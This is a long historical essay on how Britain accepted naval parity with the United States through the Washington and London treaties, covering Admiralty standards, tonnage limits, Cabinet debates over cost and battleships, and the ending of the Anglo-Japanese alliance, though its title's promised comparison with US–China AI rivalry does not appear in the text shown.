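# How Britain Accepted American Naval Parity, 1921–1936, and Whether the United States and China Could Do the Same in AI

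## What did naval parity mean, and why was it a transfer of power?

Anglo-American naval parity was equality in warships between Britain and the United States, set by treaty between 1922 and 1930. Britain had had the world's strongest navy for well over a century. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 it accepted the same limit on battleships as the United States, and in London in 1930 the two countries extended parity to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They quarrelled through much of the 1920s and their armed services drew up plans for a war, but they remained at peace, as they had since 1815. Japan, Britain's ally from 1902, also signed both treaties, but was at war with Britain by the end of 1941.

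Parity here means equality between two navies, measured in whatever unit a treaty names. Codified parity means equality that both sides have accepted in an agreement as a limit on themselves. Two fleets can happen to be equal for a year or two without any agreement, but Britain accepted parity by treaty. Hall's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), concludes that the treaties allowed Britain to hand naval supremacy to the United States "under the guise" of conceding parity, with little friction and little public recognition. Equality could amount to a surrender of supremacy because of what the British used their navy for.

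### What the two navies were for

Britain could not feed itself. Most of its wheat came by sea, as did the cotton for its mills, and an enemy that controlled the surrounding waters could have starved the country without invading it. H. H. Asquith, Prime Minister from 1908 to 1916, called command of the sea desirable for other powers but "a matter of life and death" for Britain. An MP quoted him in the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard*. The navy also held together an empire connected by sea, carrying troops between its territories and guarding trade.

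Britain's chief weapon against another great power was blockade. Its warships stopped merchant vessels bound for the enemy, including neutral ones, so that the enemy ran short of materials and money. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan turned this practice into a theory in 1890. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993) summarizes his argument that seaborne trade makes a country rich, and that whoever destroys the opposing battle fleet controls the shipping lanes, keeps the trade and denies it to the loser. Mahan therefore wanted big ships massed in one fleet and saw little value in hunting merchant ships one by one.

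Geography made the British fleet more effective than its size suggested. Hall points out that Britain controlled the four sea routes out of Europe: the English Channel, the North Sea, the Strait of Gibraltar and the Suez Canal. With a fleet close to home, Britain could shut in every European rival and protect distant colonies without keeping a strong force near them. This worked only as long as no important navy existed outside Europe.

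The American case for a navy was different from Britain's, and weaker if judged by need. The U.S. Naval Institute's *American Naval Policy* (1928) describes the United States as "virtually an island" in its dealings with every country except Canada and Mexico, says its navy is as important to it as England's is to England, and concludes that the fleet must be second to none. Yet the same article acknowledges that the country has plentiful raw materials, and it was in no danger of being starved. Hall traces the modern American fleet to a wish for prestige in the 1880s, before Mahan's teaching, the war with Spain in 1898 and a search for export markets. British admirals thought in terms of need and never quite understood why the Americans should have as many ships as Britain, while American admirals thought in terms of rank and saw no reason to have fewer.

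### Ships and tons

The treaties dealt in classes of ship. The sizes below are Hall's, for the end of the First World War.

| Class | Usual size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) | about 28,000 tons, with the largest at 41,200 | fighting, or deterring, the enemy's battle fleet |
| Cruiser | 3,000 to 5,000 tons, with new ones near 10,000 | scouting, blockade, attack on trade and its defence |
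| Destroyer | about 1,250 tons | screening fleets and convoys against torpedo craft and submarines |
| Submarine | 500 to 1,000 tons on the surface | sinking merchant ships |

The aircraft carrier was still an experiment. The battlecruiser was a capital ship that had less armour than a battleship but was faster, making about 31 knots against a battleship's 21. "Dreadnought" was the common name for any capital ship modelled on HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906, whose main guns were all large and which made earlier battleships second-rate.

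Cruisers mattered most in the quarrels that followed. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official text of the Washington treaty, caps every warship other than a capital ship or carrier at 10,000 tons, with guns of no more than 8 inches. Navies promptly built up to the cap. The 1930 London treaty, in a clause that the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, separated cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, known as heavy cruisers, from the rest, known as light cruisers. By Hall's figures, an 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles and a 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell about ten miles, though a ship could carry more 6-inch guns and fire them faster.

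The Washington treaty limited tons and not ships because a simple count would have treated the British battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, as equal to the American battleship *Delaware*, at 20,000. Guns, armour and engines all add weight, so a limit on tonnage limits their total and leaves each navy to choose its own mixture. The unit was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew and ammunition aboard but no fuel, so that the fuel a navy needed to cross oceans did not count against its allowance. Tonnage did not measure age, speed or the quality of crews. The treaty gave Britain and the United States an equal ceiling of 525,000 tons of capital ships, but that ceiling applied to future replacement. For the time being, Britain could keep 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons and the United States 18 totalling 500,650.

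Hall explains why parity suits some classes of warship better than others, which helps in understanding what came later. Two battle fleets of about the same strength deter each other, so rough parity can leave both countries secure. Trade defence is different because hunting one raider on a shipping route takes many ships. A country that wants its merchant ships safe therefore needs far more cruisers than its rival has, and two rivals cannot both have that advantage. The number it needs depends on the length of the routes, the number of bases and the use of convoys, and Hall compares the planners' elaborate formulae to asking how long a piece of string is.

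### From two powers to one

For twenty years before the First World War, British governments measured their navy by the two-power standard. Lord Salisbury, the Prime Minister, stated the rule in 1889 that Britain's fleet should match the combined fleets of any two great powers that might join against it. Parliament voted the money that year in the Naval Defence Act. In a Commons debate in December 1893, recorded in Hansard, a speaker called the standard a cardinal part of national policy and named France and Russia as the two powers.

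The formula became contentious when the United States came to have the world's second-largest navy. In November 1908 Asquith accepted a strict version, under which Britain would have 10 per cent more capital ships than the next two powers combined (Hansard 1908). Within months ministers were saying that this did not cover the United States. Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, wrote in a published letter that it would be "absurd" to build against the Americans, since no humanly conceivable combination against Britain would include them. Charles Craig, an opposition MP, replied in the debate of 26 May 1909 that war with the United States was highly improbable but not impossible, and that Britain had to count any navy that could be used against it, whatever its owner's present intentions.

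Asquith answered that the American fleet was the second largest in the world if counted by "noses", but that it could not count the same as a German fleet a few hundred miles from the English coast, because its base was 3,000 miles away with no coaling stations on the way. He added that the two-power standard was a rule of thumb and should not be treated like the Ten Commandments. The United Press Association's *Imperial Defence*, a cable that reached New Zealand the next day, ran under a headline stating that the government had abandoned the standard.

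Hall also dates the standard's end to 1909, and adds that the Admiralty had concluded Britain had neither the money nor the shipyards to build against Germany and the United States together, a reason ministers were slower to give in public. Strictly, though, the government redefined the standard in 1909 and still claimed to follow it. Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912) records the open break on 18 March 1912, when Churchill, by then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), announced that the working rule was a 60 per cent superiority over Germany in dreadnoughts. Churchill argued that the old formula, applied to Europe alone, now set too low a requirement, because one well-drilled German fleet was more dangerous than two allied fleets of middling quality. He said that people had begun including the United States only to make the formula yield a big enough number, and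 that it had stopped making sense as a result.

For some years before 1914, the British government left the American navy out of its calculations of how large a fleet Britain needed, because it was focused entirely on Germany. After German crews sank their own interned fleet at Scapa Flow in Orkney on 21 June 1919, the American navy was the only one left to measure against.

On 17 March 1920 Walter Long, First Lord of the Admiralty, stated the new rule that the navy "should not be inferior in strength to the navy of any other power" (Hansard, 1920). Historians call this the one-power standard. Long presented it as a principle that every past government had shared, which was true in the sense that a fleet equal to two rivals is not inferior to one of them. But the new target was far below the old minimum. Long also said that only the American navy compared with Britain's and that the idea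 of competing with it was "repugnant", and he hoped that the two countries might rival each other in reductions. A fortnight later, a written answer put American naval estimates at about £112 million at the current rate of exchange, £28 million above Britain's (Hansard, 1920). The British government had thus accepted equality as a standard, though not yet as a limit, more than a year before the Washington conference.

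### Giving way before 1914

Britain could more easily leave the Americans out of the sum because it had already stopped opposing them in their own hemisphere. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain arbitrate its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana, and hinted at war. The United States had only three modern battleships, but Hall writes that Britain could not spare ships from home waters to face them because affairs in Europe were too dangerous. Salisbury's government agreed to arbitrate.

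Two more concessions followed. An 1850 treaty had barred both Britain and the United States from exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Britain gave up that safeguard in 1901, and the United States built and fortified the Panama Canal alone, which let it move one fleet between two oceans. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the boundary between Alaska and Canada sided with the three Americans, over the protests of the two Canadians. Hall calls the policy "outright appeasement". One motive was Germany. Another was Canada, which would be at risk in any war with the United States because nobody could defend its 3,000-mile land frontier.

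British naval deployments changed to match policy. The Royal Navy had used Halifax, Bermuda and Jamaica as bases for blockading the American coast in the war of 1812–15. A century later these bases supported a small cruiser squadron that policed the West Indies and showed the flag in South America, and shortly before 1914 the Admiralty recalled even that squadron. By 1913 the American fleet was as large as Germany's. Britain had made no promise about fleet numbers, and a British government could in principle have sent the ships back, but by then Britain had lost the power to coerce the United States in American waters.

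### Steel, and what changed hands

The diplomacy reflected a shift in industrial power. Hall puts Britain's industrial output behind Germany's by the early 1890s. By 1913 the United States made about four times as much steel as Britain, and navies needed steel for hulls, armour and guns. The American share of the world's manufacturing capacity also exceeded those of Britain and Germany combined. Congress had been slow to fund a fleet, and the country had built only eight modern dreadnoughts when war broke out in Europe. In 1916, however, Congress authorised sixteen capital ships in a single three-year programme. With that funding, the United States could turn its industrial capacity into naval strength about as fast as its shipyards could build.

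What parity meant depends on an old dispute over whether sea power makes a country rich or wealth gives it sea power. The Admiralty agreed with Mahan that sea power came first. In October 1919 it told the Cabinet, in a memorandum that Gamble quotes, that Britain owed its leading place among nations to its long pre-eminence at sea and could not give up one without damaging the other. On that view, parity threw away the source of British greatness. The historian Paul Kennedy argued that since the Industrial Revolution economic strength has produced military strength more reliably than the other way round, and that a country in relative decline can ruin itself by holding on to commitments from better days. On his view, parity only reflected a shift that steel figures had shown for years. Gamble finds this too neat, noting that British shipyards coped well with the demands of the war and that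 wealth does not automatically turn into weapons. The objection is fair, but it casts more doubt on the timing of the shift than on its direction. Britain could still build warships, but it could not expect to outbuild a country with four times its steel if that country decided to compete.

When a rising state overtakes a leading one, as happened here, political scientists call it a power transition. In some theories this brings a danger of war, because the leader may fight while it still can, or the newcomer may fight for a standing that the leader refuses it. Gamble cites a related suggestion by the historian Geoffrey Blainey that when states' relative strengths keep shifting, they have more occasion to disagree about which is stronger, and so to fight. A ratio fixed by treaty removes at least some of that uncertainty.

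Naval parity transferred power first of all by giving the United States a veto over Britain's use of sea power against it. A supreme British navy could blockade the American coast, as it had in 1813, or stop American merchant ships during a war with another country and ignore the complaints. A navy of equal size could not count on doing either. Even with equal total tonnage, Britain could be weaker in a given place because it had to spread its ships across home waters, the Mediterranean and an eastern empire. The United States, in turn, gave up the freedom to use its steel to build a larger navy than Britain's.

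The bargaining ran through four conferences, the last three of which are Hall's main subject:

- November 1921 to February 1922, Washington: five powers limit capital ships and aircraft carriers, with equal totals for Britain and the United States.
- June to August 1927, Geneva: Britain, the United States and Japan fail to agree on cruisers.
- January to April 1930, London: the same three powers limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
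- December 1935 to March 1936, London: Japan walks out, and the treaty that remains restricts the size of ships but not of fleets.

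## Why did Britain accept parity by treaty instead of building against America?

At the end of 1918 Britain had 42 capital ships and the United States had 16 dreadnoughts. Three years later Britain agreed to an equal limit, because the Americans were building and Britain was not. In 1916 Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which the US Navy delayed during the war to build convoy escorts and then resumed. According to Gamble, many of Britain's capital ships were old, so finishing these sixteen ships and three battleships authorised earlier would have given the United States more modern capital ships than Britain by 1924.

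### The quarrel at Paris

President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress in 1918 for sixteen capital ships on top of the first sixteen, at least partly as a bargaining tool. The bill let him cancel the ships if diplomacy produced an agreement, and Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, told a congressional committee that authorising them would help Wilson at the coming peace conference. David Lloyd George, the British Prime Minister, had already told Wilson's envoy, Colonel Edward House, that Britain would spend "her last guinea" to keep a navy superior to the American one.

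At Paris in the spring of 1919 Lloyd George found a bargaining tool of his own. The Senate might reject the covenant of the League of Nations unless Wilson got it amended to protect the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the western hemisphere. On 26 March Lloyd George told Lord Robert Cecil, who handled League business for Britain, to veto the amendment until the Americans gave up building against Britain. In the same weeks Admiral Rosslyn Wemyss, the professional head of the Royal Navy, called on Daniels without an appointment. His American counterpart, Admiral William Benson, arrived and objected, and Daniels later wrote that he feared the two would come to blows. Benson said that British attempts to stay supreme at sea would lead to war.

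Cecil and House settled the matter over a few days in April. Britain would support the League covenant with the amendment. The United States would abandon or modify the 1918 programme, and would wait until the peace treaty was signed before starting the remaining ships of the 1916 programme. Gamble calls this a truce. Britain kept its lead for the moment, but the Americans still had the 1916 programme, which was enough to bring them level.

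### A standard without ships

The British Cabinet then made it nearly impossible to respond by building more ships. In August 1919 it told the armed services to assume that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years. It also set a naval spending target of £60 million a year and ruled out new construction. The war had raised the national debt from about £650 million to about £7,800 million, and servicing it took two-fifths of tax revenue.

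Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, had supplied much of the reasoning that July. He called war with the United States "almost unthinkable" and thought Britain could not win one. He still wanted a fleet no weaker than America's, in case an anti-British president used naval superiority to put "unbearable pressure" on Britain. To get both safety and economy, he proposed persuading the Americans to reduce their fleet together with Britain. Lloyd George tried this in September, when he sent the former Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, to Washington. Grey's instructions stated that Britain would not count the US Navy as a possible enemy when planning the next year's fleet. Wilson had fallen ill, and Grey found nobody who could negotiate.

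In January 1920 Admiral David Beatty, who had succeeded Wemyss, told ministers that Britain had two options left. It could approach the United States about limiting navies, or it could build until its fleet was at least equal to the one America then planned. Two months later the government announced the one-power standard, but the accompanying naval budget of £84 million included no money for new capital ships. The government had publicly committed itself to equality but had no means of maintaining it for more than a few years.

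In November 1920 the Admiralty asked for eight capital ships, four to be started in 1921–22 and four the year after. Lloyd George responded by setting up an inquiry into whether the navy still needed such ships, which delayed the decision until March 1921. In March and again in April, Arthur Lee, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, made it known that Britain was ready to discuss naval disarmament with the United States, according to the naval history website Navy General Board. Britain's declared standard was already equality with the strongest other navy, so Lee was in effect offering parity.

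In the summer of 1921 Britain pursued both shipbuilding and negotiation. In July President Warren Harding asked the other powers whether they would attend a disarmament conference, and then on the 20th the Cabinet authorised the first four ships despite the Chancellor's warnings about cost. By October, before the Americans proposed parity, the Admiralty had conceded the principle. It wrote that more than equality would be desirable, but that in present conditions "we shall be put hard to it to obtain absolute equality". Its plan for the conference gave Britain and the United States the same three-to-two advantage over Japan.

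### Hughes's offer and Balfour's answer

Arthur Balfour, a former Prime Minister aged 73, led the British delegation with few instructions. He was to let the other delegations make proposals and then criticise them. Winston Churchill, the Colonial Secretary, had suggested announcing a further battleship programme, on paper only, that Britain could trade away, and the Cabinet had given Balfour permission to do this.

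Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, left little room for such tactics. Only eleven men knew of his plan before he announced it at the opening session on 12 November 1921. He proposed that the three main naval powers stop building capital ships, scrap many of those they had, and build no more for ten years. The United States and Britain would each be limited to 500,000 tons of capital ships and Japan to 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and none could be replaced before it was twenty years old. Hughes offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, built or unfinished, totalling almost 850,000 tons.

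The British naval staff accepted the ratio and the scrapping within a day but objected to the ten-year building holiday. They feared that, without orders, the firms that made armour plate and heavy guns would close, and that every navy would then need to replace its old ships at the same time. They foresaw six or seven years of frantic work, with up to six ships under construction at once, and preferred a slow, steady programme. They also wanted the cruisers that protected trade left out of any limit. On 15 November Balfour told the conference, speaking of the American plan, "We think it should be accepted; we firmly believe it will be accepted." He left the objections for committees to discuss.

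The hardest bargaining came in December, over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. It was newly finished and partly paid for by public subscription, and Japan refused to scrap it. Keeping it would leave Japan with two ships of the latest type, and Hughes said the United States and Britain would then have to build to match. The Americans could complete ships already on the slipways. Britain had none at that stage, so Balfour asked to build two of the new 48,000-ton battlecruisers the Cabinet had authorised in July.

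Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the chief Japanese delegate, was willing to agree on his own responsibility, but Hughes refused and insisted on 35,000 tons. The Navy General Board's account of these talks attributes his firmness to the knowledge that Britain could not realistically afford a new naval race. Balfour gave way, and Britain got two 35,000-ton battleships and agreed to scrap four older ones in exchange.

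### The terms

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its ceilings on total capital-ship tonnage were slightly above Hughes's opening figures, and each equalled a whole number of ships of the largest permitted size.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, eventual ceiling | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| The same in ships of 35,000 tons | 15 | 15 | 9 |
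| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| Exceptions to the first American plan | builds two new battleships | completes *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | keeps *Mutsu* |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | no limit on numbers | no limit on numbers | no limit on numbers |

France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons of capital ships. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives the carrier figures, which had little immediate effect because no navy had anywhere near that tonnage of carriers. The treaty also let each navy convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them.

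The United States scrapped large ships on which it had already spent heavily, while Britain gave up ageing battleships and four new battlecruisers that were still mostly designs. The United States gave up more steel and money, and in return Britain formally gave up its claim to be the first naval power.

Japan accepted its lower ratio in return for Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they stood. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that this helped Kato because an American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would have no strong forward base for fuel and repairs, and would arrive weaker than it set out. The article covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Britain planned a large base at Singapore, which a Cabinet committee had declared non-negotiable.

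### What building would have cost

The Admiralty's request of November 1920 included a forecast of the battle fleets in 1924–25, which Gamble reproduces. It sorted ships by whether their designers had been able to use the lessons of Jutland, the 1916 fleet battle in which three British battlecruisers blew up. The last row sums the rows above.

| Type of capital ship | Britain, building nothing | Britain, with eight new ships | United States | Japan |
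|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed after Jutland, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| At least 30,000 tons, guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| At least 25,000 tons, smaller guns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 26 | 27 | 16 |

If Britain built nothing and the United States finished its building program, the United States would have 50 percent more capital ships than Britain, and twelve of the newest type to Britain's one. Japan would also be well ahead of Britain in the newest ships, which is why Beatty warned that Britain might fall to third place. With the eight new ships, Britain would come within one ship of the American total. It would still have only nine of the newest type to America's twelve, but Beatty was willing to accept that because he expected the British designs to be better.

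The eight ships would have cost £75 million over five years. Spending would have peaked in 1923–24 at £20.5 million, about a quarter of the whole naval budget for 1920–21. Docking them would have added to the cost, because the later designs were 112 feet wide, to make room for compartments that would absorb the blast of a torpedo, and no royal dockyard could take a ship wider than 100 feet. Equality would also have come late, since the Admiralty calculated that even if work began promptly, Britain would be below the one-power standard from 1923 to 1925.

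So Britain could have spent £75 million to reach roughly the same position that the treaty gave it while allowing naval spending to fall. This is the strongest British argument for the treaty, and it doesn't depend on affection for the United States. Supremacy would have required Britain to build far more than the Admiralty had asked for, or the Americans to stop building.

The Americans might have stopped building, because the forecast assumed that Congress would pay for every ship, and Congress was reluctant. The American economy shrank by 17 per cent in 14 months during the slump of 1920–21. In December 1920, according to Navy General Board, Congress failed to pass a vote allowing further funding of the 1916 programme. Senator William Borah was meanwhile calling for Britain, Japan and the United States to halve their building. When the conference met, the Harding administration still had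 only part of the money.

A bolder British government could have waited for Congress to lose interest. But it would have had to wait without ordering ships, since Andrew Bonar Law, then Lord Privy Seal and one of Lloyd George's closest colleagues, expected British orders to rouse American pride and lead Congress to provide the money. If he was right and Britain waited too long, it would have lost years that it could not make up. Harding was also prepared to threaten a naval race. According to Dingman, he told Hughes that the Americans would talk sweetly at first, but would declare a race if the other powers refused. It is impossible to know whether Congress would have backed him, but the treaty meant that Britain did not have to take the risk.

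### Money

Most historians have explained the British decision by poverty, and the Cabinet's papers contain much evidence for this. In October 1921 the Cabinet committee preparing for Washington stated that its aim was to cut spending on armaments as far as the Empire's safety allowed. It accepted the Treasury's view that without an immediate cut the government could balance the budget only by raising taxes. Lloyd George had also appointed a committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a former First Lord, to look for savings across the government, and the armed services were the obvious target.

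Yet Britain could have afforded the £75 million. Navy General Board puts interest on the debt at about £1 million a day, so the eight ships would have cost about eleven weeks' interest, spread over five years. The Cabinet authorised four of them in July 1921. Navy General Board treats the orders that followed as bargaining counters that the Treasury never meant to fund, but Gamble reports that ministers judged these four ships necessary to match American and Japanese construction, and that only the second four served as a paper programme. The accounts are hard to reconcile on ministers' intentions, though both leave it doubtful that Britain would have completed all eight.

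The Treasury worried less about the price of eight ships than about the prospect of eight more after them. Austen Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, warned in November 1920 that a building competition with America would end all hope of reducing naval spending "for an indefinite time". The United States had the larger economy and could answer each British programme with another. Cost therefore explains well why the Cabinet preferred an agreement to an open-ended race. It explains less well why ministers were content to save on battleships in particular, when the Admiralty had told them for years that sea power consisted of battleships.

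### Doubts about the battleship

According to Gamble, Britain accepted parity because the Cabinet had stopped believing the Admiralty. Jutland had ended without a decisive British victory, and the admirals' supporters and critics were still arguing about it in print. German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's imports. In 1920 retired admirals argued in *The Times* that the submarine and the aeroplane had made the big ship obsolete. Lloyd George hoped they were right. Hankey noted in his diary that the Prime Minister wanted to be able to prove "that the Capital Ship is doomed".

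The inquiry of early 1921, chaired by Bonar Law, gave him part of what he wanted. Bonar Law asked Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes whether Britain could keep the trade route to Canada open in a war with the United States, with or without equality in battleships. Keyes admitted that the navy could not keep it open all the time, but said it could escort a large convoy. Bonar Law replied, "You would lose the war and lose Canada for the time being." If he was right, matching the American battle fleet ship for ship would not protect what Britain most needed to protect.

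Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, head of the naval college at Greenwich, gave ministers a more careful reason to wait. He thought the capital ship was still the basis of sea power, but argued that these ships would be useless if Britain could not also afford the cruisers, small craft and bases they needed. He recommended research instead of the programme, and suggested that a much smaller battleship might be sufficient.

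The committee split evenly. Bonar Law, Geddes and Sir Robert Horne, the President of the Board of Trade, found no adequate evidence that the capital ship was obsolete, but doubted that it was wise to build expensive ones just then. Beatty, Churchill and Walter Long, Lee's predecessor as First Lord, wanted construction to begin immediately. No witness had offered a convincing substitute for a battle fleet.

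Ministers had heard enough doubt about battleships from naval officers to overrule the Admiralty when it asked for eight ships, and to believe that a ten-year pause in building might do Britain little harm if aircraft and submarines kept improving. Gamble goes further than his evidence when he concludes that, by the time of the conference, ministers no longer thought battleships would decide a conflict at sea. Four months after the committee reported, the same Cabinet authorised four of the largest warships in the world, and in December Balfour spent three days bargaining for permission to build two. Ministers who thought battleships useless would have gladly accepted the pause and saved the money.

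### Votes

Dingman argues that the negotiators went to Washington to gain political advantage at home. His best example is Harding, the new President, who had won a huge majority but had a reputation as a lightweight. Borah's campaign for disarmament was threatening his control of foreign policy. Harding resisted it at first, then saw how popular the cause was and took it over. He wanted a plan drastic enough to convince voters that he meant it, which explains the boldness of Hughes's speech better than any naval calculation does.

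Lloyd George was under similar pressure. The newspaper owner Lord Rothermere was running an "anti-waste" campaign against government spending, and voters who had been promised homes and pensions after the war were reluctant to pay for battleships. Lloyd George told his colleagues that the inquiry he was proposing would satisfy public opinion while the government reaffirmed the one-power standard. He was trying to avoid blame for either waste or the loss of command of the sea, and a treaty of equality helped protect him from both charges.

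But domestic politics explains the timing of the conference better than its result. British voters wanted to spend less on the navy, and a smaller fleet that kept Britain's lead would have pleased them at least as much as one that gave it up. Britain accepted equality because the Americans would not have signed anything less, and Hughes could threaten to finish the warships the United States already had under construction.

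### Partnership

Some in the British government, including Balfour, wanted American friendship for its own sake. In 1917, as Foreign Secretary, he tried to persuade the United States to build anti-submarine craft instead of capital ships. The Americans feared that this would leave them weak after the war, so Balfour proposed that the Allied naval powers promise to help one another against attack by sea for four years. He told the Cabinet that he would have preferred a defensive alliance with America. Wilson refused any formal alliance. In May 1921, during the argument over whether to renew the alliance with Japan, Lee also told the Cabinet that relations with the United States were of "transcendent importance".

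Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, argues that the British at Washington had good reason to let the Americans appear to lead, and that this has hidden how much Britain did to bring the United States and Japan together. He sees the naval treaty as one part of a wider settlement in the Pacific and China, no part of which could have stood alone. This helps explain why Balfour accepted so quickly on 15 November, since haggling over tonnage in public would have put the rest of the settlement at risk. The *Mutsu* talks fit this account less well, because Kato was ready to let Britain have its larger ships and Hughes refused.

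Goodwill towards America also had limits. The government would not give up the right of blockade or the base at Singapore. Hankey had argued from the start that Britain should not depend on American friendship for its safety, and nobody in the Cabinet proposed to accept a navy smaller than the American one. But the hope of partnership made equality seem safe. The government could hardly have agreed to let the Americans draw level, whatever it saved, if it had expected to fight them. Because such a war seemed almost unthinkable, it could treat the one-power standard as insurance and look for the cheapest way to pay for it.

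### What Britain kept

Britain also gave up less than the ratio suggests. The historian John Ferris, quoted with approval in Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (2014), judged that Britain lost its special position at sea in principle but kept it in practice. This was because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and other smaller warships. Hughes had wanted to limit them too, but France objected.

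According to the naval staff's count of November 1921, the Royal Navy had about 322,000 tons of such ships for work with the fleet and another 180,000 tons for protecting trade. The total, just over 500,000 tons, was nearly as much as Britain's entire allowance of capital ships, and Britain was free to build more. It did so in the following years, laying down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined, according to a calculation that Dingman takes from Ferris.

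The omission suited British strategy, since an equal number of battleships might be enough, but Britain wanted as many cruisers as it could afford. The Cabinet had accepted parity in battleships, the class of ship it doubted most, and remained free to build the cruisers that Britain used every day. The United States had not promised that this would last. When President Calvin Coolidge called a second conference in 1927, he mainly wanted to extend parity to the ships that the Washington treaty had left out.

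## Why did the Empire put American goodwill ahead of the Japanese alliance?

The conference that fixed the battleship ratio also ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which dated from 1902. In the summer of 1921 the Prime Ministers of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, had met British ministers in London to decide whether to renew the alliance, and most wanted to. But the American government disliked it, and even the Prime Ministers who argued hardest for renewal thought the Empire had to stay on good terms with the United States.

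### What the allies had promised

Britain and Japan made three agreements, each replacing the one before.

| Agreement | When an ally had to fight | Area | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1902 | if a second power joined a war against its partner | China and Korea | 5 years |
| August 1905 | if any power attacked its partner without provocation | eastern Asia and India | 10 years |
| July 1911 | as in 1905, but not against a country with which it had a general arbitration treaty | eastern Asia and India | 10 years |

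*Prelude to a New World Order* (Cassidy, 1975) traces the alliance to Britain's search for a counterweight to Russia in the Far East. The first treaty, the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (UK Treaty Series, 1902), required Britain to stay neutral if Japan fought one enemy and to join the war if another power came to that enemy's aid. Japan could therefore fight Russia with some confidence that France, Russia's ally, would stay out.

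The two governments widened the promise in 1905, while Japan was at war with Russia. Under the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan* (UK Treaty Series, 1905), an unprovoked attack on one ally by a single country was enough to bring in the other. A war between Japan and the United States could therefore become Britain's war too, and relations between those two countries were getting worse. By the end of 1905 the San Francisco school board was planning to segregate Japanese children, and many Americans had begun to fear that Japan would dominate the Far East.

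Britain and Japan therefore revised the alliance in 1911. According to *Anglo-Japanese Treaty Revised*, an American newspaper report of the time, Britain asked for the most important change. Article IV of the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan* (UK Treaty Series, 1911) released either ally from having to fight a country with which it had a treaty of general arbitration, which is a treaty to send disputes to a tribunal. Britain had the United States in mind, but the article named no country and applied only where such a treaty was in force. Ten years later the Australian Prime Minister was still complaining that the exemption was only implied and could be misread.

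The 1911 agreement ran until July 1921 and would then continue until a year after either side gave notice. By then both allies had joined the League of Nations, whose Covenant required members to withdraw from any commitment inconsistent with it. In July 1920 they wrote to the League about this inconsistency. Nobody was sure whether the letter counted as giving notice. If it did, the alliance would expire in July 1921 unless the two governments acted to save it.

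### London's difficulty

According to Erik Goldstein's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, which he edited with Maurer (1994), the Foreign Office advised in February 1921 that Japan wanted to dominate the Far East. It described Britain as caught between "our ally with whom our interests conflict" and the United States, a friend that shared Britain's race, traditions and ideals. Britain would have no obvious need of Japan if it could rely on active American help, but it could not, since the Senate had twice refused to ratify the Versailles treaty and so kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The officials recommended keeping the alliance, at least until the three countries could reach an agreement together.

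Defence planners came to a similar view for different reasons. In the same collection, Michael Fry describes how a Cabinet defence sub-committee reasoned in May 1921 that Britain needed either the alliance or a navy able to fight in the Pacific. A Pacific fleet would cost a great deal in ships, docks and oil stores, and could alarm the Americans. Keeping the alliance would be cheaper but would also irritate them.

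### The argument in Downing Street

At the Imperial Conference, which ran from 20 June to 5 August 1921, Lloyd George wanted to keep both friendships. In his opening speech, printed in the official record, the New Zealand General Assembly's *Conference of Prime Ministers and Representatives* (1921), he called co-operation with the United States "a cardinal principle" and Japan "a faithful ally". He opposed dropping Japan partly because the Empire contained hundreds of millions of Asians, and he said a foreign policy that divided the world by race would divide the Empire against itself. Others in his government disagreed. A Foreign Office brief for the Washington delegation, which Goldstein quotes, recommended working more closely with the United States to restore "white solidarity".

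Foreign Secretary Lord Curzon and Balfour made the British case for the alliance when the detailed discussion began on 28 June. Curzon thought it gave Britain a strong hold over Japan's "sometimes dangerous ambitions". Balfour spoke for the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's strategic planning body. He warned against turning Japan from a faithful friend into a formidable enemy when Britain was unready to fight one.

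William Hughes of Australia (not Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State) agreed with both of them. He argued that the Empire would have more influence over Japan as its ally than as its potential enemy. Refusing to renew the alliance, he said, would shut Japan out from the Western powers and wound its pride "in its most tender spot", while a treaty would impose some of the restraints of partnership. Many Australian officials held openly racist views of the Japanese, but Fry notes that they thought the alliance indispensable because they feared Japan.

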